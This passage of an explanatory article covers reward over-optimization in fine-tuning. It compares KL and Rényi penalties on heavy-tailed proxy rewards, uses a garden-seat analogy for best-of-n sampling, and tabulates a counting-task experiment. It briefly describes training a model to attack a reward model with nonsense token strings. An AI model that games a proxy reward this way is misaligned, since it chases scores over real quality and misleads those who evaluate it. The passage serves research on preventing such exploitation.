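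To test the method, the researchers made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it usually rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that can be complete nonsense.

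Some of the benefit may come simply from a heavier penalty, because Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence and the experiments multiplied both by the same coefficient. The theory also limits only how far the proxy score can rise, and doesn't guarantee that true quality will rise with it.

### What staying close costs

All these limits depend on an output's base probability, so they restrict rare good outputs as much as rare bad ones. Suppose the garden seat that hangs on a counterweight has a base probability of one in a million. Even if it gets the highest score, best-of-16 will propose it at most 16 times in a million requests. Each request would need about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of including it. With that many draws, the collapsing chair, which has a base probability of one in 10,000, is practically certain to appear too, and will be selected instead if it scores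 higher than the hanging seat.

He and colleagues measured this drawback in a counting task. They trained an image generator on scenes with one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model drew correctly only 1% of the time.

| Training | Correct with 10 objects | Correct with 11 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 9% | 7% |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 27% | 15% |
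| No KL penalty | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 38% | 18% |

The strong penalty kept the model from gaining much of an ability it could otherwise have learned, while the weak one barely reduced the gain here. Practitioners therefore have to find the right strength by experiment, and a penalty that works for counting may be too weak for a reward that is easier to exploit.

Changing the base distribution is sometimes better than optimizing harder. If mentioning seats without legs in the request raises the hanging seat's base probability to one in 1,000, best-of-16 could propose it in up to 1.6% of requests, while still raising the probability of any other output at most 16-fold. But the same words might also make dangerous hanging seats more common, and the gardener would have to think of seats without legs first.
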